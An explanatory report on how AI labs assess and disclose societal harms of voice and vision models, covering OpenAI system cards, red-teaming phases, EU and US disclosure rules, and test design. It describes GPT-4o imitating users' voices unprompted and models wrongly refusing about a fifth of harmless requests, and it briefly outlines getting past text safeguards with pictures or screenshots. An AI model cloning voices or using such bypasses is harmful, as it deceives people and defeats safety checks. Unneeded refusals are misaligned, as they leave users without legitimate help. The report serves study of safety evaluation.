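# Societal impact assessments for voice and vision language models: what AI labs are expected to disclose

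## What is a societal impact assessment for a voice or vision model?

A societal impact assessment is the part of an AI lab's safety review that deals with harms to people and society, such as impersonation, loss of privacy, bias, manipulation and unhealthy attachment to a machine. It has more to cover for a multimodal language model, which takes in or produces images, audio or video as well as text. Labs usually publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model or product and describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

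Three system cards from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trace the subject's short history. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) covered a model that could process images, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) covered one that could also hold a spoken conversation, and the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covered one that can listen and speak at the same time. More than 150 million people a week now talk to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), a count that includes dictation.

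### What the models can do

A voice or vision model may understand images (a user photographs a menu and asks what is on it), make images from a written description, understand speech, or produce it. Products combine these capabilities freely. GPT-4o, for example, uses a single neural network to accept any mixture of text, audio, images and video and answer in any mixture of text, audio and images. OpenAI explained in a footnote to the GPT-4o system card that most of its tests for catastrophic risk, and some of its work on societal impacts, covered only text and vision, so readers have to check which capabilities each result covers.

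There are two quite different ways to build a voice system, and the older one chains separate models together. The original ChatGPT Voice used three models. The first transcribed the user's speech, the second wrote a reply, and the third read the reply aloud in a synthetic voice. The second model received only the transcript, so anything the transcript left out was lost. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, an account by two OpenAI engineers (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), lists tone and pacing among the cues that such chains ignored. Accent is mostly lost too, since a transcript of "good morning" looks the same whoever said it.

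A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly, without a separate transcription step. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which ran on GPT-4o, worked this way. The model could respond in as little as 232 milliseconds and took 320 on average, roughly the pace of human conversation, and it kept details that transcription loses. The older approach of transcribing speech for a text model happened to be safer in one respect, because the text model never received the voice and so could not guess the speaker's nationality from it or answer in a copy of it. A speech-to-speech model can in principle do both, so the lab has to train those abilities away or filter their results.

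Advanced Voice Mode still waited for a silence before it replied, and it could mistake a pause or a passing noise for the end of the user's turn. GPT-Live is full-duplex, so it can listen and speak at once. Many times a second, it decides whether to talk, wait, interrupt or call a tool. It passes harder questions to a more capable model in the background (GPT-5.5 at launch) while it keeps the conversation going. An assessment of GPT-Live therefore concerns at least two models working together. OpenAI ran the evaluations in the card with this delegation switched on, to match what users get. A successor, GPT-Live-1.1, has powered voice for paying ChatGPT users since 15 October 2026, and OpenAI opened it to outside developers in November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026).

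### What a voice or a face adds

A face or voice reveals a person's identity more often than typed text does. Often the person in a photograph or recording is not the user and has not agreed to its use. OpenAI treats identifying people from pictures as a privacy risk in the GPT-4V card, and does the same in the GPT-4o card for speaker identification, which means naming a person from the sound of their voice. A photograph can also reveal where its subject is.

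The same ability also has real uses. Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind and partially sighted people, tested GPT-4V for describing users' surroundings through a phone camera. Its testers repeatedly asked what the people around them looked like, which OpenAI noted a sighted person learns simply by being in a public space. As a compromise, OpenAI worked towards a product that would describe people's faces without naming them.

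Fraudsters can also use a convincing copy of someone's voice. OpenAI uses the broader term "unauthorised voice generation" for a model speaking in any voice it doesn't have permission to use. This can happen without a malicious user. While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI saw rare cases in which the model imitated the person talking to it without being asked. The company's main defence, then and now, is to limit the model to a fixed set of preset voices. Since 31 July 2026, it has also marked supported GPT-Live output as AI-made with a provenance signal in the form of a hidden watermark.

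Voice models can also give social cues that people are used to hearing from each other, such as GPT-Live's "mhmm" while the user talks. These cues could encourage emotional reliance, which means depending on a model for support or company to a degree that may harm the user. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a test that checks replies against the company's policies on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". Early evidence of such reliance on voice models was thin. OpenAI reported in the GPT-4o card that some testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together", and that these instances looked benign. They are a reason to study the matter over months, as OpenAI said it would, but they are little evidence of how common such bonds are. Red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave so that the lab can find faults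 before release, were also concerned that a false claim might persuade more listeners when the model delivers it with feeling.

Users can also get around safeguards that labs built for text by using sound and images. For example, a user can replace the word "kill" with a picture of a knife, or upload a forbidden request as a screenshot. Sometimes the words and the picture are each harmless alone but harmful together.

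### Three kinds of unfairness

OpenAI grouped several of its tests in the GPT-4V card under the heading "Harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service". The terms come from research on algorithmic fairness and recur in later cards.

Representational harm lies in the portrayal itself, when a system stereotypes a group, demeans it or leaves it out. The standard examples come from image generators. *Social Biases Text To Image Generation* (2023) compared the pictures such models made for various occupations with US labour statistics. DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, produced almost no women when prompted for a chief executive or a computer programmer, fewer than in either the statistics or Google's image search results. In notes on the model's risks, quoted in Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*, OpenAI had warned of "reinforcing stereotypes, erasing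 or denigrating" groups of people. Voice models can cause similar harm. If a user plays a recording and asks "how intelligent is this speaker?", a model that answers based on accent demeans everyone who shares that accent.

Allocative harm occurs when somebody loses a job, a loan, a place or some other good. For example, an employer might feed recorded interviews to the same model and reject the candidates it rates as unintelligent. A security guard might ask a model an image question from the GPT-4V card, "who is more dangerous?", about two visitors and turn one of them away. The model's output may be word for word the same as in the representational case, but here somebody acts on it, and a lab that tests a model before release mostly cannot see that. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4V card that even if a model recognises traits equally well across groups, the setting in which people use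 it can lead to unequal harm.

Quality-of-service harm means that a system works less well for some people than for others. For example, a voice assistant may misunderstand speakers with a particular accent. Before vision language models existed, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her colleagues later documented how much more often computer vision made errors on darker-skinned women.

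OpenAI's system cards treat the question about intelligence as a request for an ungrounded inference, which is a conclusion about a person that the image or audio cannot support. For audio, OpenAI's list of such inferences includes race, religion, occupation, personality and criminal history. A separate category, sensitive trait attribution, covers conclusions that the audio could plausibly support, such as accent or nationality. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences and to hedge its answers about sensitive traits ("they sound like they have a British accent"). The boundary seems less firm than these definitions suggest, because nationality is a legal status and many people with British accents hold other passports. The policy has also differed by medium. For images, GPT-4V refused most requests about sensitive traits such as age and race.

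### Where the system card came from

The system card developed from a simpler document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one or two pages. The record would state who built the model and when, what it was and wasn't meant for, how its makers had measured its performance and on what data, and any ethical concerns and caveats.

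Mitchell and colleagues chiefly called for results broken down by group and by combinations of groups. A face-analysis tool might perform acceptably on women overall and on dark-skinned people overall but still fail on dark-skinned women, and a single average would hide that failure. They compared this to car safety, where crash-test dummies with typically female characteristics were introduced only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in real side impacts. Their two sample cards described a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, and each had a task narrow enough to make a two-page record feasible.

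Products are harder to describe than individual models. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) pointed out that the same image classifier might flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier would explain neither product. Meta proposed a card for the whole system instead and piloted it on Instagram's ranking of posts. The company acknowledged that a card goes out of date as the system changes and that too much detail can help an attacker.

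OpenAI took up both ideas, and a footnote in the GPT-4V card credits them along with the company's 2022 paper on the risks of DALL·E 2. The GPT-4V card, published in September 2023, had grown beyond the original format. It runs to eighteen pages and combines measured refusal rates with screenshots of the model's mistakes. For the GPT-4o card of August 2024, OpenAI drew on more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages. The two cards put somewhat less emphasis on group-by-group results than was originally proposed. The GPT-4V card charts how accurately the model recognised race, gender and age, with bars for the best- and worst-served groups, and the GPT-4o card includes a comparison across voices, but neither breaks down most of its other safety scores in that way.

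These documents have never had settled names. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists documents called "system cards" under the heading "Model cards". The title also doesn't guarantee much about voice or vision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a general-purpose model, has one short heading for vision in its table of contents, between disallowed content and accidental data deletion.

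Labs now collect their cards on permanent websites, which partly addresses Meta's concern that documents become outdated. Anthropic (2025) launched its Transparency Hub with counts of banned accounts and government data requests, and the hub now also summarizes each model and links to the full cards. OpenAI launched a Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported the company's reasoning that cards give results at launch, whereas it could update a hub periodically. OpenAI's current site, *Deployment safety*, lists cards for GPT-Live-1.1 and the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.6 alongside those for its general models.

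### Societal harms and catastrophic risks

A system card usually covers two kinds of risk, which labs handle under different rules. For catastrophic risks, a lab follows its own safety framework, which sets out the severe risks it tracks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, its Preparedness Framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI could not release a model that passed the "high" threshold in any category until safeguards had lowered its score to "medium". The GPT-4o system card set no comparable threshold for accent bias, voice copying or emotional reliance. OpenAI described those risks, reported its measurements and mitigations, and released the model on its own judgement.

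The societal part is also harder to find. The GPT-4o card has a section called "Societal Impacts", but it covers only emotional attachment, health, science and under-represented languages. OpenAI also describes fraud, disinformation, surveillance and unequal performance as societal impacts, but reports the results on them elsewhere in the card. The GPT-Live card has no section of that name. Its societal assessment consists of safety tests on spoken prompts, including one for emotional reliance, and a paragraph on red teaming whose topics include impersonation, speaker identification, childlike voices and self-harm.

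The line between the two kinds of risk has also moved, in a way that matters for voice models. In 2024 OpenAI treated persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk. It was the only category in which GPT-4o reached "medium", and that was because of its text; OpenAI rated its voice "low". By July 2026 persuasion was no longer one of the tracked categories, which were biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The closest topic in the GPT-Live card is "scams and manipulation", which OpenAI lists as a subject of its red teaming but does not score.

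## Who expects a lab to disclose these harms, and what do they ask for?

Labs publish societal impact assessments largely by choice. Several companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish such material, but nobody can enforce the promise. EU law mostly either requires labs to give test results to a regulator in confidence or restricts what labs and their customers may do, without requiring a report. California requires labs to publish information, but mainly about catastrophic risks.

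### Voluntary commitments

In July 2023 a group of AI companies, including OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The sixth, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to publish a report on every significant new model within scope. Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations, what adversarial testers found, the model's significant limitations and its effects on "societal risks such as fairness and bias". A company may withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The White House's September version, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeats the reporting commitment. In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI said that publishing the card was consistent with these commitments.

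The reporting promise names only fairness and bias as societal risks. Privacy appears in a separate commitment to do research, and the document doesn't mention impersonation or emotional reliance. A lab would have to decide for itself whether the words "such as" extend the promise to these other risks. The companies also promised only a "discussion" of societal risks, so a paragraph with no measurements would arguably be enough.

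The scope is unclear too. The commitments apply to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and they list GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2 among the examples of that frontier. Almost any major voice model released today is in scope if the frontier stays fixed at July 2023, but if it moves, a voice model weaker than the best text models falls outside. GPT-Live, which passes its harder questions to another model, could be one such model.

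The companies also promised watermarks or other provenance signals for AI-made audio and images, but exempted output that is readily recognisable as coming from a company's AI system, "such as the default voices of AI assistants". Under that wording, OpenAI did not need to watermark GPT-Live's preset voices.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The current US administration has not replaced the commitments with a similar scheme. CIO Dive reported that in May 2026 President Trump dropped an executive order on the day he was due to sign it. The order would reportedly have let federal agencies review models before release if the companies agreed.

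The other main voluntary scheme is the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process, in which AI companies publicly answer a common set of questions. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes OpenAI's answers. One question is how the organisation tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development. In its answers, OpenAI mentions red teaming, outside collaborations and evaluations of chemical, biological, cybersecurity and autonomy risks. These answers are useful for comparing companies' procedures, but they don't measure how often a particular voice model copies its user.

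### What the EU requires of model providers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, and for the systems built on them, such as ChatGPT. Model providers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is to start enforcing them a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

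Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, a provider must document how it trained and tested its model and the results of its evaluation. It must give this file on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Companies that build products on the model receive separate documentation of its capabilities and limitations. The public receives only a summary of the training content, and officials must keep the rest confidential.

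A lab could therefore find that its voice model is much worse at understanding Nigerian speakers than American ones, record the gap in its technical file, and comply with Article 53 without telling the public. It could also skip the test entirely, because the Act requires providers to document the testing they did but doesn't list societal harms that every provider must test for. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces the minimum contents of the file, which apply "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

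Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in another adequate way. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* offers a standard documentation form. Signatories must update the form when the model changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release. These records could let a regulator trace how a voice model changed between updates, which outsiders usually can't do.

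### Systemic risks and harmful manipulation

Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold.

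According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the only societal harm raised by voice models on this list, and the Code defines it narrowly, as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. That definition would not cover the use of a cloned voice to trick one pensioner out of her savings.

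This requirement partly reverses OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from its list of tracked risks. The company now covers harmful manipulation in a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet specific regulatory obligations.

Signatories' assessments could still cover impersonation, privacy and bias. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and write scenarios for how each could arise. Privacy and freedom from discrimination are fundamental rights in EU law. But the AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than that list suggests. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to a law firm's marked-up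 copy of the Act, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Voice copying fits that definition badly, because cheap specialised tools can already do it. A lab could argue that accent bias doesn't fit either, because speech recognition has always had it. The chairs of the safety chapter favoured a narrow reading and urged the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. But the definition also mentions a model's reach, which supports a broader reading, since a fault in an assistant as widely used as ChatGPT affects far more people than the same fault in a hobbyist's program. The narrow reading will probably prevail in practice, because the lab first decides which risks to list.

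The main report goes to the AI Office, even for risks that make the list. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. A provider need not publish one for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. A lab might well argue that a voice version of an existing text model qualifies.

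The Code also covers harm after release. If a model's involvement leads to a death, the signatory must report it to the AI Office within ten days of learning that the model was involved. The limit is fifteen days for serious harm to physical or mental health, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If dependence on a voice assistant led to a user's breakdown, the regulator could therefore learn of it even if the lab had never assessed emotional reliance as a systemic risk. The Code does not require the signatory to publish the report.

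### Marking AI-made voices and images

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is about informing people who hear or see AI output. The European Commission's text of *Article 50* requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says this exception should be read narrowly. Someone who opens ChatGPT and taps the voice button presumably knows they are talking to AI, but someone who answers a phone call from a fluent voice that says "mhmm" in the right places may not.

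Providers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The EU delayed this duty until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market on 2 August. OpenAI introduced its GPT-Live watermark just before 2 August. Article 50 does not exempt assistants' default voices, so it is stricter on this point than the promise made to the White House.

Because people can't hear a hidden watermark, the Act places a separate duty on deployers, meaning those who use an AI system professionally. A deployer who makes a deepfake must disclose it in a way that people can perceive without special tools, and can't rely on the provider's watermark. A deepfake here is AI-made or altered content that resembles a real person, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. An advertising agency that copies an actor's voice must therefore disclose it, though fraudsters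 are unlikely to follow any such rule. The Act doesn't cover purely personal use, so a teenager who copies a teacher's voice for a joke doesn't have to disclose it, at least under this law.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the AI Office supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A separate voluntary code gives companies an approved way to meet the marking and labelling rules. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that this code doesn't cover the notices telling people that they are talking to an AI or that emotion recognition is being used. Companies have to rely on the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) for those notices.

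None of this shows the public how well a safeguard works. For example, a lab can mark all the audio its model generates without disclosing how often the model speaks in the wrong voice.

### Identity, emotion and bias in EU law

The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning personal data that software derives from their physical or behavioural characteristics. It bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, deployers must tell people exposed to such a system that it is operating.

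This definition treats the two designs of voice assistant differently. A language model that receives only a transcript can infer from the words that a caller is angry, without using biometric data. A speech-to-speech model can also use the sound of the caller's voice. It may still fall outside the definition, which depends on purpose, and a general assistant that speaks more gently to an upset user was not obviously built to recognise emotions. A call centre that used the same model to score its employees' moods would find it much harder to argue that the definition did not apply.

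The Act also bans biometric systems that sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. This list overlaps considerably with the ungrounded inferences that OpenAI trains its models to refuse, but it omits intelligence, personality and occupation, as well as accent and nationality. For providers, the ban covers only systems released for "this specific purpose". It is probably lawful to sell a general model that guesses a speaker's religion when asked, but a customer who uses it to sort job applicants by religion breaks the law.

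The Act has a similar gap for identification. It describes biometric identification as comparing one person's data with a database of other people's. A shop that checks visitors' faces against a gallery of suspected thieves fits that description, but a chatbot that recognises a politician's voice from its training may not, because it has no database in the usual sense. The Act bans identification outright only when police use it in real time in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person. It also bans companies from building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or CCTV.

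The EU has postponed stricter rules, originally due in August 2026, for permitted but "high-risk" uses, which include many biometric systems and hiring tools. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date for this group as 2 December 2027. Until then, an employer who uses a voice model to rank recorded interviews does not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

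The same amending law made it easier to test for bias. A lab may need to know the ethnicity of its test speakers to find out whether a model works less well for an ethnic group, but EU data protection law restricts the use of that information. A new Article 4a lets providers of any AI model process such data where strictly necessary to detect or correct certain serious biases, though it "does not create any obligation" to look for them.

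Two older bans are relevant to persuasion and emotional reliance. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The other covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social situation in a similarly harmful way. A companion voice designed to keep a lonely teenager spending money might break the second ban, but a pleasant assistant that people simply become attached to would not.

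The Act's newest ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, explains that "realistic" can refer to a person's voice as well as their face or body. The ban applies to a general image or voice model if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, so in practice a lab will need test results to defend itself, though it doesn't have to publish them.

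It is too early to say how much effect any of these bans will have. The original ones became enforceable in August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found about six months later that no authority had announced any action under them.

### What US law covers

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, comes closer to requiring a system card. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, which the law defines as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The report must state the model's intended uses and the kinds of output it can produce, so a lab has to disclose that a model generates audio. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

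The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out nearly every harm in a societal impact assessment. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property loss. It must also happen in one of a few ways, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model's escape from its developer's control. The list includes theft by deception when an AI commits it without meaningful human oversight, so an autonomous voice scam could qualify if it stole more than $1 billion in one incident. Thousands of separate family-emergency scams with cloned voices probably would not, whatever their total losses. The definition also excludes biased speech recognition and lost privacy.

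New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach and also concentrates on severe, large-scale harm. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Bills to regulate frontier AI are still pending in Congress.

Older and more specific laws do cover the societal harms. Many states let people sue over commercial use of their likeness, and Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 extended that state's protection to imitations of a person's voice. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get consent before they collect voiceprints or scans of face geometry. Discrimination law applies to employers who reject candidates because of race or national origin,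 even if a model recommended the rejection.

These laws require companies to publish very little. Illinois requires them to publish a policy on how long they keep biometric data. California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, requires operators to publish their protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither law requires companies to publish test results.

Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a lab stated in a system card that its product blocked every attempt to copy a voice, and knew this was false, the claim could count as deceptive. That gives voluntary disclosures some legal weight. It may also discourage labs from making precise claims, since any figure they publish could turn out to be false.

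### Which harms each source covers

In the table, "public" means the lab must publish something about the harm or has promised to. "Regulator" means confidential disclosure to an authority, and "conduct" means a limit on behaviour that doesn't require a report on the model's tests. "By implication" marks harms that the White House commitments cover only if a lab treats them as societal risks.

| Harm | White House commitments (voluntary) | EU rules for model providers | EU Articles 5 and 50 | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Other US laws |
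|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a voice or face | Public, by implication | Regulator, if tested | Conduct | Nothing, short of catastrophe | Conduct |
| Identifying a person | Public, by implication | Regulator, if tested | Conduct | Nothing | Conduct |
| Inferring traits or emotions | Public, by implication | Regulator, if tested | Conduct | Nothing | Conduct, if it leads to discrimination |
| Working less well for some groups | Public | Regulator, if tested | Nothing | Nothing | Conduct, in areas such as hiring |
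| Manipulation | Public, by implication | Regulator for the most advanced models; public summary if necessary | Conduct | Nothing | Conduct, if commercially deceptive |
| Emotional reliance | Public, by implication | Regulator, if tested or after serious harm | Conduct, in severe cases | Nothing | Public, for suicide protocols only |
| Intimate images or audio without consent | Public, by implication | Regulator, if tested | Conduct | Nothing | Conduct |

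## How do labs turn a worry about voice or images into a published number?

Almost no law specifies which societal harms a lab must test for, or how, so each lab designs its own tests. OpenAI explained its procedure in some detail in the GPT-4o card. The company listed the risks it could foresee, and outside red teamers looked for more. OpenAI then turned their findings into repeatable tests, added safeguards, ran the tests again and published scores. The steps overlapped, and red teaming of the version for outside developers was still under way when the card came out in August 2024.

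### What testers can find

OpenAI gave more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries access to GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. Their fields included law, child safety and steganography (hiding messages inside other material). They worked in four phases, each with a newer version of the model.

| Phase | Testers | Version of GPT-4o | Input | Output | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
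| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | One request, one reply |
| 2 | 30 | In development, with early safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges and longer ones |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions with better safeguards | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Longer |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the iPhone app | Audio, video | Audio | Longer, in real time |

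In the first phase, testers could find out whether the model would read out instructions for a crime, but not whether it would comply after ten minutes of coaxing. The second phase let them test that, and let them combine a spoken question with a photograph. They didn't talk to the model live through the app, as customers would, until the fourth phase, so they could hardly have found a fault that depended on timing or live video before then. By then OpenAI was comparing final candidates, which presumably left little time to retrain the model.

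The tester counts for the phases add up to 170, so some people probably took part more than once. Together the testers spoke 45 languages, many of which probably had only a few testers each.

OpenAI also learned about GPT-4V from people's everyday use of it. Be My Eyes began its trial with nearly 200 people in March 2023, and by September 16,000 users were requesting an average of 25,000 image descriptions a day. They found ordinary errors that someone trying to provoke bad behaviour might miss, such as the model confidently naming a dish that was not on the menu it was reading. OpenAI also gave early access to more than a thousand other users and examined a sample of their prompts from July and August to learn how people used the model to identify others, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. About a fifth of the prompts asked for a general description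 or explanation of an image, including questions such as "who is this?" OpenAI used what it learned to refine its tests.

Red teaming of GPT-Live began before the model had any safety training, which gave OpenAI a baseline. Two more rounds followed as the company added safeguards. Testers worked without the filters that monitor conversations in the finished product, so they could see how the model behaved on its own. The early results led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It found that the model already followed company policy on voice cloning and impersonation. OpenAI concluded from the later rounds that its fixes were robust, but readers can't check this because the card doesn't give the number of testers, their languages or how many of their attempts succeeded.

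Even with those figures, red teaming would not produce a failure rate. It can show that a model can misbehave, but a red teamer who spends a week looking for a fault will find it more often than a user who isn't looking.

### From a finding to a test

To measure a fault, a lab needs a fixed set of prompts and a rule for marking the replies. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used simple rules, such as whether the reply broke a policy or whether the model refused. People, automated graders or both marked the replies. The score is the share of acceptable replies, so 0.93 means 93 in every 100. OpenAI reused some red-team material with various voices and examples to check that a safeguard worked beyond the case that had prompted it. It also generated artificial data from some of the findings.

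The lab can then run the same test before and after it adds a safeguard. OpenAI's main safeguards for GPT-4o were training the model to respond differently and running separate programs, called classifiers, alongside it to detect and block bad output. One classifier checked transcripts of both sides of the conversation for harmful language. For several risks, the card compares an early version of GPT-4o with the released version.

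OpenAI used two types of test for GPT-4V. A refusal evaluation measures how often the model declines requests it should decline. An accuracy evaluation measures how often it picks the right answer from five options, so a model that guessed at random would score about 20%. High accuracy can be a risk, since a model that solves CAPTCHAs well could help bots get past them.

OpenAI did not publish numbers for some worries about GPT-4V. Medically trained red teamers found that the model could interpret a scan correctly on one occasion and wrongly on another. It also confused left and right. Doctors view a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image shows the left side of the body, and a model that gets this wrong could place a tumour in the wrong lung. OpenAI published examples and said the model was unfit for any medical function. It also used examples to describe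 problems with hate symbols. GPT-4V could explain the historical meaning of the Templar cross but missed its use by modern American hate groups. OpenAI said it had added refusals for some obviously harmful requests, but not all.

These examples are arguably more informative than a refusal rate, because readers can see what went wrong. But readers can't tell from them whether the next model is better.

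### Reading text tests aloud

Labs already had large collections of safety tests for text models when they began to release voice models. OpenAI adapted its collection for GPT-4o by converting each prompt to speech with Voice Engine, its own text-to-speech system. GPT-4o answered in speech, and a text classifier scored a transcript of the answer. OpenAI evaluated the audio itself only where it had to, such as in tests for voice copying.

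This method lets labs compare the same requests in writing and in speech. GPT-4o's replies were "not unsafe" 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. OpenAI concluded that its text safety training carried over well to speech. That seems fair, although unsafe replies rose from 5% to 7%, a relative increase of 40%. The table doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't tell whether the difference is due to chance.

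The same table includes a score for avoiding unnecessary refusals, which was 0.81 in text and 0.82 in audio. GPT-4o therefore wrongly refused nearly a fifth of the harmless requests in this test. Labs need this measure because a useless model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score.

OpenAI acknowledged that Voice Engine might misread a prompt, which could make GPT-4o fail because of the audio rather than its own limitations. It also acknowledged that equations, computer code and text that relies on its layout are awkward to read aloud, so it left out or rewrote such prompts.

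A more serious problem is that synthetic speech is cleaner than real speech. OpenAI tested a range of accents, but it acknowledged that the converted tests might not capture differences in intonation and emotional tone, background noise, or cross-talk (several people speaking at once). When someone says "I'm fine" while crying, their voice carries information that a flat reading of the same words lacks. It is also normal to use a voice assistant in a noisy place, such as a kitchen with a television on and children arguing.

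Transcripts of the answers lose information too. OpenAI noted that they miss background noises, sound effects and replies in the wrong voice. They would also miss tone, so a comforting sentence spoken sarcastically would get the same mark as a sincere one. The 0.93 therefore describes the model's choice of words in response to clear, artificial speech.

### Replacing words with pictures

OpenAI adapted its text tests for images in a similar way. It took GPT-4's tests on subjects such as self-harm and erotic or violent content, and replaced up to two words in each prompt with pictures. OpenAI said it did this to make sure that images did not offer an easy way around safeguards designed for text. It also turned known attempts to defeat its safeguards into images. In a test of this kind, GPT-4V and a separate refusal system together met the company's target of refusing 100% of the disallowed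 requests. That score applies only to known attempts, and people keep inventing new ones.

Tests converted from text cover only harms that can be put into words. They can't show what a model will do with a photograph of a stranger, because the text version has no equivalent. To test abilities that depend on the image itself, OpenAI used public image collections, including CAPTCHAs and photographs from different places.

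Recent cards still have a separate section on vision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has sections called "Vision" and "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts", and another on how the models performed in cases that users had flagged.

### Testing GPT-Live with real recordings

With GPT-Live, OpenAI addressed one of the weaknesses it had acknowledged two years earlier by building a test from real users' voice conversations. These users had agreed to share their recordings to improve OpenAI's models. OpenAI first checked that they had not since opted out or deleted the recordings, and took steps to remove personal information. It calls the recordings "production prompts" because they come from the product in use.

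OpenAI writes that it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and then evaluates it. It is not entirely clear from this description whether the model heard the recording or received only the transcript. The recording would have included real accents, hesitation and noise, while the transcript would have kept real people's words but lost the sound of their voices.

For a second test, OpenAI generated written requests from its safety policies, aiming at difficult cases and the boundaries of what it allows, and converted them to speech. Synthetic prompts like these let a lab test situations that rarely turn up in recordings. But requests derived from a lab's own rules may resemble its training material more than what its users say. OpenAI cautioned that strong results on these prompts might not carry over to real use. It described the production prompts as more ambiguous, with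 longer histories and users who kept pushing for an unsafe answer. Failures on production prompts could be subtler and less severe.

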